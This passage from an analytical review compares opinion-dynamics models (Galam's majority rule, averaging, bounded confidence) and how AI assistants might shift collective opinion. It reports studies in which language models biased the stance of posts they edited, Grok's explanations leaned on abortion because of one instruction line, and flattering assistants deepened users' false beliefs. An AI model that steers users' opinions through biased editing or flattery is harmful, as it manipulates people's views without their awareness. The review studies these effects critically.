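Political hostility can also make people reject what they hear. Starnini and colleagues cite an experiment in which conservatives became more conservative after following an automated Twitter account that shared opposing views. In other experiments, people moved towards a source's view more often than away from it. A later study found only weak evidence of rejection, which appeared when people strongly disagreed and also differed in ideology. Rejecting opponents' views strengthens the division between two camps, unlike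 the behaviour of Galam's contrarians, who turn against the majority of their own group and so pull each camp towards an even split.

### A committed quarter in online groups

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established practice. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, ten groups of 20 people took part. Participants met online in changing pairs and earned money when both chose the same name for a picture. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one. Minorities of about 25% or more replaced the established name, but smaller ones failed.

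In the supplementary materials, Centola and colleagues describe each group as a homogeneously mixing population, in which anyone could meet anyone, as in the majority model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that real people can produce a tipping point under those conditions. The experiment's threshold is higher than the model's 17.2% for groups of three, which is not surprising if people judge the prevailing name from more than two or three encounters. If everyone uses the name that most of their recent partners used, the threshold is the same as for people who consult their contacts. By derivation, this is about 24% when people go by their last eleven partners.

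A name in this game is useful only if other people use it. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and anyone who kept the old name after the others had switched failed to match them and lost money. A political belief can rest on values, personal experience or loyalty to a party, so someone can keep opposing a tax even if their neighbours support it. Opposing political opinions can also coexist for decades. A committed quarter of a group would therefore probably find it harder to change a settled political belief than to change a name.

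The comparison works better for what people say in public. If people could lose friends or a promotion by disagreeing openly, they choose what to say partly to match what others say. Public opinion could then appear to change suddenly while private beliefs change much less.

### Galam's forecasts

Demming writes in *The laws of division* (Physics World) that correct predictions are the key test of a model and the reason Galam's work is so striking. Galam's record includes explanations after the event, conditional warnings and definite forecasts, which deserve different amounts of credit.

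| Vote | Galam's claim | When he made it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2000, Germany 2002 | Contrarians made near ties inevitable | Afterwards | Already known |
| Germany 2005, Italy 2006 | More near ties would follow | Before, without naming a country or date | Leads of 1 point and 0.1 points |
| French referendum on the European constitution, May 2005 | "No" would win | February 2005, in Le Monde | "No" won with 54.7% |
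| United States 2016 | Donald Trump could win if he kept provoking voters in the right way | September 2016 | Trump won the presidency but not the popular vote |
| France 2017 | Marine Le Pen could win if enough of her opponents stayed at home | Before the vote | Le Pen lost with 33.9% |
| United States 2020 | Trump would probably win again | Before the vote, with journal publication in 2021 | Trump lost by 4.5 points |

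Galam's most successful forecast was of the referendum, which he made three months ahead, when polls still favoured "Yes". It followed from a mechanism he had published in 2002, in which debate can turn a majority against a reform if undecided groups stay with the status quo. But anyone who expected support for a reform to fall during the campaign would have made the same forecast without the model.

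Galam argued that Trump's provocations in 2016 activated prejudices that voters did not acknowledge, so evenly divided groups settled in his favour. Debate should then have produced a majority for Trump, but Hillary Clinton won the national vote by 2.1 percentage points. The mechanism could still have operated in the states that decided the election, though the result alone does not show that it did. Galam later described his paper as a prediction of Trump's victory, although its conclusion depended on how Trump campaigned.

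The warning about Le Pen relied on turnout, not on majority rule. If 42% of voters preferred her and 90% of them voted, while only 65% of her opponents' supporters did, she would win with 50.07% of the vote. The arithmetic is right, but her actual support and the actual difference in turnout were both too small for her to win. The 2020 forecast was a clearer failure, since Galam again judged that the balance of prejudices favoured Trump, who lost.

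These forecasts depend on how the model breaks ties. In groups of four, the tipping point can lie anywhere between 23% and 77%, depending on which side ties favour and how strongly. Galam did not measure this bias in advance but judged which prejudices voters held. A correct forecast may therefore reflect his political judgement more than the equation, and an incorrect one does not refute the equation. Testing the equation would require estimating the tie-breaking bias and the share of contrarians before the vote, then publishing the predicted result with a margin of error.

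### Do close elections point to contrarians?

Galam expects a public with enough contrarians to produce a result "very close to 0.50", with chance deciding the winner. Two of his examples fit well. Germany's two largest parties were about 6,000 votes apart in 2002, and Italy's two coalitions were about 25,000 apart in 2006. In the model, with 20% contrarians and electorates of this size, chance would typically produce a lead of between 12,000 and 20,000 votes. But the two German parties were more than 400,000 votes apart in 2005, and Galam chose his examples because they were close.

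Later elections fit the model less well. From 2004 to 2024, the winner of the American popular vote led by 1.5 to about 7 percentage points. In French presidential run-offs from 2007 to 2022, the winner led by 3 to 32 points. These leads are too large to arise by chance in a population that contrarians hold at 50–50.

We can ask what contrarian share would produce such results if opinion had settled by election day. Rearranging the formula for the resting points in groups of three gives, as a derivation,

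c = (1 − m²)/(6 − 2m²)

where m is the winner's lead. A 54–46 result requires 16.6% contrarians, and a 66–34 result requires 15.5%. Almost every contested national election would therefore need a contrarian share within about one percentage point of the threshold, which would be a remarkable coincidence. A shared push could also produce such leads, but the closeness of elections would then depend on how nearly outside influences balance, not on contrarians.

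The rival explanation is that parties adjust their programmes until each attracts about half the electorate. This is usually described as competition for the median voter, who has equal numbers of voters on either side. Galam objects that the parties in his examples had very different programmes. American parties have also moved apart, as Starnini and colleagues show with voting records from the House of Representatives, while presidential elections have remained fairly close. But parties with very different programmes can still divide the electorate evenly if they are equally far from the median voter on opposite sides.

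Local results help distinguish between the explanations. Many American counties vote 80–20 for one party, and lopsided counties on both sides add up to a fairly close national result. If contrarians exceeded the threshold everywhere, debate would bring every community close to 50–50, even if it had no contact with the others. Competition between national parties can explain the observed pattern, because parties need to balance the country as a whole and not each county.

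Starnini and colleagues also report that the voter model, in which people copy individual contacts, can reproduce how vote shares varied across American counties between 1980 and 2012. Another model, which combines copying with outside influences, explains similar data. These fits do not prove that voters copy each other. But because neither model needs majority rule, election results alone provide little support for the stronger amplification in Galam's model.

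### Are the models meant to predict anything?

Critics within the field have long complained that modellers rarely compare their equations with data. Chacoma and Zanette report that the physicist Paweł Sobkowicz reviewed many opinion models and found that only a tiny fraction had explicit quantitative links to real life. His 2020 paper *Whither Now, Opinion Modelers?* returned to the problem. Chacoma and Zanette write that the lack of evidence leaves many models as "mere metaphors". Moussaïd and colleagues criticise physics-based models for not testing their assumptions about how people influence each other.

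Starnini and colleagues distinguish calibration from validation. Calibration means estimating a model's parameters, such as the share of contrarians, from data. Validation means testing the model's predictions against what happens. Experiments on individuals can help with calibration, and elections and surveys can help with validation. The team argues that models represent society only if researchers keep testing them in this way, and says good survey data are underused.

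Modellers can reply that they are looking for mechanisms. Many of them aim for "generative sufficiency", which means finding a few rules that are enough to produce a pattern such as consensus or polarisation. A simple model can do this without predicting any election. Galam's equation, for example, produces both near-unanimity and lasting disagreement.

This reply supports the model as an account of what could happen, but it doesn't show that contrarians caused a particular close election. It also doesn't support Galam's stronger claims, which include forecasts. In his 2026 paper on contrarians who respond to the size of the majority, he proposes using the results to design "disruptive strategies" that would secure either a majority or an even split. Anyone who acted on that advice would need to know how many contrarians there were and what made them defect.

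### How fast does public opinion change?

Overall opinion changes much more slowly in surveys than in the basic model. Starnini and colleagues describe an analysis of the European Social Survey, a regular survey across Europe, which found that the distribution of opinions varied less from year to year than between countries or topics. Repeated interviews with the same people show that individuals often change their answers while the overall distribution stays the same. Contrarians in Galam's model produce a similar balance. But above the contrarian threshold, the model moves every issue to 50–50, whereas each issue in the surveys keeps its own distribution.

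Large changes in opinion happen, usually over years. In Gallup's polls, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27% in 1996 to 53% in 2011 and 70% in 2021. Under majority rule alone, an opinion with 27% support would have disappeared, so something else must have raised support, such as generational change, campaigning or new personal contacts.

Even after reaching a majority, support grew slowly compared with the model. It took ten years to rise from 53% to 70%, which takes five rounds in the basic model, so each round would have to last about two years. If people instead discuss the issue every week, the slower version of the model implies that only about 0.8% of them follow their group's majority in a given week. A contrarian share close to one sixth could also explain the slow change.

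This slower pace affects what a shared push can do. If a share f of people follow their group in each round and there are no contrarians, the push needed to overturn a unanimous public is, as a derivation,

h = f/(8 + f)

When everyone follows the group, this gives the same 11.1% as before. At the 38% rate of following in Franzen and Mader's experiment, it gives 4.5%. At a rate of 0.8%, it gives only about 0.1%, which matches the central estimate of the weekly push from AI assistants. The figure falls because friends who rarely sway each other also rarely undo the assistant's influence.

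But if discussion is that weak, it can't explain why chatbots' effects fade by nearly a fifth each week. People must then be returning to their earlier opinions on their own, and only the lasting part of the assistant's effect should count towards the push. In the British follow-up, 14% of the effect remained after five to ten months. Counting only that share reduces the central estimate to about 0.014% per week, well below the amount needed to overturn a unanimous public.

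Such a push could still decide the outcome when opinion is closely divided. At the same slow pace of discussion, it would lower the tipping point to about 48.2%, compared with 49.99% if everyone followed their group every week. But starting from an even split, the favoured side would need about six and a half years to build a ten-point lead.

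## What do models built for AI influence predict?

Galam devised his equation long before AI assistants existed, and the push h is an addition to it. Researchers modeling AI influence have mostly started from a different rule, in which opinions lie on a continuous scale and people average what they hear. Under the best-developed version of that rule, a small shared bias shifts opinion in proportion to the bias and never tips it. A model of flattering assistants does have tipping points, but they come from conversation with the assistant rather than discussion among people.

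### AI that edits what people write

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues, combines measurements of bias with a model of how it spreads. It covers AI that alters or explains the messages people exchange, such as LinkedIn's tool for improving posts, which ran for more than two years.

The team asked nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families to improve tweets or turn one-sentence arguments into posts while keeping the user's voice and meaning. The original texts were written by humans and covered 13 contested topics. Five automatic classifiers then scored each text before and after editing, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

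All the models shifted opinions, mostly in similar directions. Google's Gemma 3 12B made tweets more favourable on every topic in the Twitter collection except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the bias may be a general tendency towards positive wording. Models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with their editing (0.41). The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but edited tweets against it.

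For the main analysis, the researchers kept only edits that left a post on its original side, reasoning that few users would publish a post that contradicted their views. In the majority model, such edits would add nothing to the push, because only changes of side count. The scores also come from classifiers, so they don't show whether human readers would notice the difference or respond to it.

### Averaging with a lasting attachment

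To work out what such edits do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapt a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an initial opinion x₀ and never entirely gives it up. In every round, their new opinion is

x' = λx₀ + (1 − λ) × (average opinion their neighbours appear to hold)

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give their initial opinion, and not the growth factor of the majority model. Neighbours appear to hold whatever their edited posts express. In the simplest version, editing moves every opinion x part of the way towards a fixed point ν (nu), which the AI leaves unchanged:

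edited opinion = (1 − w)x + wν

The weight w measures how strongly the AI edits; the paper writes m for 1 − w. Editing the initial opinions once would shift their average by w times the distance from that average to ν. The paper calls this the one-off bias. The final shift is larger or smaller than this by the factor

(1 − λ)/(λ + (1 − λ)w)

The formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them.

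Suppose initial opinions average 0.5, the AI's fixed point is 0.7, w is 0.1 and λ is 0.3. The one-off bias is 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.02. The factor is 0.7/0.37, about 1.9, so the total shift is about 0.038 and the average settles at about 0.538. The shift grows because people who have read edited posts write slightly different posts, which the AI then edits again. If people give their initial opinion more than half the weight, the factor is below 1 and the network weakens the bias.

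### Why the shift is proportional

If two populations have the same initial opinions but different current ones, each round shrinks the largest difference between them to at most (1 − λ)(1 − w) of its previous size, which is 63% in the example. The two populations must therefore converge to the same opinions, so there is only one equilibrium. Under majority rule without contrarians, differences instead grow near an even split, where each round multiplies a small lead by 1.5.

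The model has a single equilibrium, so it has no tipping point. If the AI's fixed point is twice as far from the average initial opinion, the final shift is twice as large. The shift is also reversible. If the editing stopped, 30% of the remaining shift would disappear in each round, and less than a tenth would be left after seven rounds.

A yes-or-no poll could still show a large swing. Suppose that half the people in the example start at 0.25 and half at 0.75, and that everyone hears the whole population. We derive that discussion without AI brings the two halves to 0.425 and 0.575. Editing with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.038 to both, so nobody crosses the midpoint. A weight of 0.3 adds 0.082, which moves the lower half above the midpoint and raises the poll result from 50% to 100% in favour. Initial opinions would vary more in a real population, so the result would rise steeply with the editing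 weight rather than jump. The change would also reverse if the editing weakened, unlike a change past a tipping point.

### Simulations on a Twitter network

Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated the model on part of the Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They replaced the straight-line editing rule with curves estimated from Gemma's actual edits and applied them to a fixed share of users. In one set of runs, 40% of users initially leaned in favour of abortion. Without AI, the average opinion stayed against abortion. The average was more favourable when a larger share of users had their posts edited.

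The shift was largest when initial opinions were nearly balanced and the AI favoured the minority. With 60% of users adopting the tool, the shift reached 8.9 times the one-off bias. That is unusually large by the straight-line formula, whose factor can never exceed (1 − λ)/λ. A factor of 8.9 requires people to give their initial opinion at most about a tenth of the weight. At the stubbornness of 0.3 used in the abortion runs, the limit is 2.3.

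Curved editing rules also make tipping possible in principle. If the AI edits every post and everyone hears the whole population, a derivation shows that a second stable state can exist only if editing magnifies small differences of opinion by a factor of more than 1/(1 − λ), where λ is stubbornness. At a stubbornness of 0.3, that factor is 1.43. An editor that turned lukewarm posts into emphatic ones could magnify differences this much near the middle of the scale. In the simulations, some individuals' opinions kept changing, but the average settled.

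### One line in Grok's instructions

The same team examined whether a platform can control such a bias. On X, users can ask Grok to explain a post. The researchers took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and used X's published instructions for the feature to collect 1,170 explanatory claims. Another model then classified the claims.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority of the claims supported the post's position and 4% opposed it. The estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

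The team then removed each of the four guidelines in turn. Only one accounted for the gap: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Without it, neither the gap in support nor the smaller gap in opposition was statistically significant.

The audit covered posts from 2016 on a single issue and did not measure the effect on readers. It does show how easily a provider can change the direction of a shared push. Most non-neutral claims agreed with the post, and this agreement favours neither side overall. Averaged over both kinds of post, however, the estimates leave a net lean of about 14 points towards the pro-life side. Gemma's edits leaned the other way on the same issue, so someone who used both tools would receive partly opposing pushes.

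### When people ignore distant opinions

In bounded-confidence models, people average only opinions close enough to their own. Li, Su and colleagues added an AI with a fixed opinion to such a model in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (2023). Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a later journal version as one of the few earlier attempts to include AI in models of opinion dynamics.

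Li and colleagues divided people into those who ignore the AI, those who average its opinion with their neighbours' when it is close enough to their own, and those who adopt its opinion. When everyone was in the second group, opinions on a scale from −1 to 1 had a standard deviation of 0.370, which is 38.6% higher than the 0.267 without AI. When everyone was in the third group, opinions had no spread, but this follows from the assumption that they all adopt the AI's opinion.

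They describe the larger spread as a benefit of moderate use. A less favorable interpretation is that an AI that never changes its opinion keeps nearby people from changing theirs, while everyone out of range drifts elsewhere. Their results support this interpretation, since opinions were more divided the further the AI's position was from the population's initial average.

An AI with no opinion of its own can have the opposite effect. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) simulated 500 people and an "Oracle" that reports their average opinion. Without the Oracle, people often settled into separate clusters of opinion. When everyone took the Oracle into account, however far the average was from their own opinion, they all converged on one opinion, even if they gave the Oracle a weight of only 1%.

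Such a small weight is enough because nothing counteracts it. Two clusters too far apart to influence each other both move 1% closer to the average in each round, so the distance between them halves in about 69 rounds. Eventually they come within range and merge. But clusters often survived when people consulted the Oracle only if its view was already close to theirs.

Rodrigo's result is the clearest case of AI producing a uniform opinion without any bias, but it depends on people having no lasting attachment to their initial views. If people gave those views even a tenth of the weight in each round, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, their opinions would continue to differ indefinitely.

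### Assistants that flatter

In the majority model, assistants that agree with their users slow the debate down but don't change where it ends. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, instead assume that agreement makes a person more certain. They measure belief by its log-odds, H, which is zero for someone undecided, positive for someone who leans towards a false belief and negative for someone who leans towards the truth. If the person has no bias of their own, the rate of change is

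aH − 2r sinh(H)

The first term is the assistant's encouragement, which grows with the user's lean. Its strength, a, is the product of how much the assistant echoes the user and how much the user responds to flattery. The second term is the user's tendency to return to doubt, which depends on a rate r and grows faster than H when belief is strong.

If a is below 2r, doubt is strong enough to return the user to being undecided. If a is above 2r, the undecided state becomes a tipping point with an attractor on each side. When r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. A user with a = 0.9 drifts back to 50% certainty, while one with a = 1.5 ends up about 84% sure of whichever view they first leaned towards.

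This is spontaneous symmetry breaking within one person. It need not push a population towards either side, since people who lean in opposite directions become more certain of opposite views. The central assumption is also doubtful for politics, since chatbots that agreed with people did not raise their confidence in the experiments described earlier.

In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) place many such users in a social network, where each is also drawn towards their neighbours' beliefs. They study how a population tips out of a shared false belief. A few well-connected "teachers" start with the false belief, then move away from it at a steady speed and pull the others along. At a critical moment, the false belief stops being stable and the population leaves it.

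The paper also compares a few fast teachers with many slow ones, keeping reach multiplied by speed fixed. The few fast teachers do better if teachers initially hold the false belief more strongly than the population does at its tipping point, because slow teachers would spend longer reinforcing the error they are supposed to correct.

The tipping points in this model come from the assistants' encouragement, not from discussion between neighbours. The pulls between neighbours cancel out in the population's average, so if everyone holds nearly the same belief, that average follows the equation for a single user. That equation has two stable states only if the encouragement is strong enough. When both states exist, a shared outside influence must exceed a threshold to overturn an established belief, as under majority rule. With r at 0.5 and a at 1.5, the derived threshold is 0.33 in the equation's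 units.

The paper's illustrative runs don't meet the condition for tipping. If a user moves towards the false belief at rate r₁ and away from it at rate r₂, there are two stable states only if a exceeds 2√(r₁r₂). The runs use rates of 0.8 and 0.4, which give a threshold of 1.13, but set a to 1. Those simulated users therefore have only one stable state, the false belief, and the teachers gradually move them away from it. Without the teachers, the belief would return. Ghosh and colleagues checked their formula against simulations of the same model, not against human data.

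### Language models in place of people

In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) had language models play both the people and the assistants. They report 50,000 simulated group discussions of 50 controversial statements, though the conditions they list multiply to 50,000 for each of their three models. Over several rounds, simulated people rated a statement on a five-point scale, heard another person's rating and reasons, and in most conditions also heard from an assistant. The assistant had instructions to agree, disagree or stay neutral, and sometimes received the user's previous answer or personal profile.

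In mixed groups, a neutral assistant without personal information changed the final average rating by 0.069 points compared with discussions without AI. A disagreeing assistant changed it by 0.123 points, or by 0.211 if it had the user's profile. Profiles also made agreeing assistants more influential. A disagreeing assistant that knew only the user's previous answer had no greater effect than one without personal information. Among like-minded people, even the neutral assistant changed the average by 0.123 points, which Grisold and Schneider attribute to its moderating influence on an echo chamber.

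All these figures are absolute differences, averaged over the statements, so an assistant that raised support for half the statements and lowered it for the rest would score as high as one that always raised it. Random variation between runs also adds to the score. The results therefore can't be used to estimate the shared push, and the paper presents them as hypotheses to test on people.

Experiments in which language models talk only to each other show why such tests are necessary. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 agents debated whether a ship remains the same after all its parts have been replaced. Half strongly agreed at first and half strongly disagreed. Agents running on Llama moved towards agreement in most networks, while those running on Gemma stayed split almost exactly 50–50. When agents also learned what their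 neighbours thought, the Gemma population began to move too.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran networks of 20 agents for 80 rounds, mainly with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents usually reached a near-consensus, at about the speed an averaging model predicts. But the averaging model correctly predicted whether they would end up for, neutral or against only 32% of the time, no better than chance. The outcome depended instead on the topic, with agents drifting against bitcoin and in favour of veganism even when most had started on the other side.

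In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek V3 followed averaging rules closely, but those running on Mistral Large did not. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) derives a tipping point for AI agents, beyond which a stubborn minority forces the rest to adopt its opinion, much as committed people do in the majority model.

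Convergence among such agents is weak evidence about people, because copies of one model share the same training and biases, unlike neighbours in a town. The results also depend on the experimenters' instructions. When Yazici and colleagues stopped telling agents how much weight to give their own opinions, the final disagreement doubled. These experiments are more useful for predicting what groups of AI agents would do if they took part in human debates.

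### The same push under different rules

To compare averaging with majority rule, we can treat the push h as the weight w and place the assistant at the far end of the scale (ν = 1). The table gives our derivation of where an evenly divided population ends up. The figures are A's share of the population for majority rule and the average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, for averaging.

| Rule | Push of 0.1% | Push of 1% | After the push stops |
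|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, no contrarians | 100 | 100 | Stays at 100 |
| Majority rule, 10% contrarians | 85 | 86 | Settles at 85 |
| Averaging, no weight on initial opinions | 100 | 100 | Stays at 100 |
| Averaging, 10% weight on initial opinions | 50.4 | 54.1 | Returns to 50 |
| Averaging, 30% weight on initial opinions | 50.1 | 51.1 | Returns to 50 |

With the assistants' push at its central estimate of 0.1% per week, the predictions thus range from unanimity to a change too small for a poll to detect. The outcome here depends more on whether people keep returning to their initial opinions than on the strength of the push. If people average opinions without returning to their initial ones, they also reach unanimity, but much more slowly than under majority rule.

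The models differ in what keeps opinions diverse over time. Under majority rule, it is contrarians and separate communities, and under averaging, it is people's initial opinions. In bounded-confidence models, people stay divided because they ignore views far from their own. In the flattery model, they stay divided because assistants reinforce opposite leanings.

### Which observations would tell them apart?

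Withdrawing the assistant would be one way to test which model fits better. Under averaging with attachment, opinion returns to where it was, while under majority rule a new majority persists once it has passed the tipping point. The persuasion experiments favour attachment so far, since most of a chatbot's effect faded within months. But they followed individuals without changing the views of whole communities, so participants returned to friends who still held the old opinion, and majority rule would also pull them back.

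Averaging and majority rule can also be tested by looking at who changes their opinion and by how much. Averaging predicts many small compromises, while majority rule predicts that outvoted people switch sides completely. In the experiments described earlier, people who revised a factual answer usually compromised, but groups tipped when the choice was between naming conventions, which allow no compromise. The appropriate rule may therefore depend on whether an issue allows intermediate positions, like a tax rate, or only two options, like a yes-or-no referendum.

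Bounded-confidence models predict that people far from the assistant's view will ignore it. Persuasive chatbots won over too many opponents to fit this prediction well, although those people had agreed to take part and could not simply ignore the chatbot. Flattery would widen the gap between users who began on opposite sides, but would change the average opinion little.

The most direct way to distinguish proportional change from tipping is to vary the strength of the influence across similar but separate communities. Averaging with straight-line editing predicts that opinion shifts a little further with each increase. Majority rule with few contrarians predicts that an established majority barely moves until the influence reaches a threshold, and then collapses. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users on a real platform. Such a study could test both the size of the response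 and whether it lasts by assigning different strengths of editing to whole communities and later switching the editing off.
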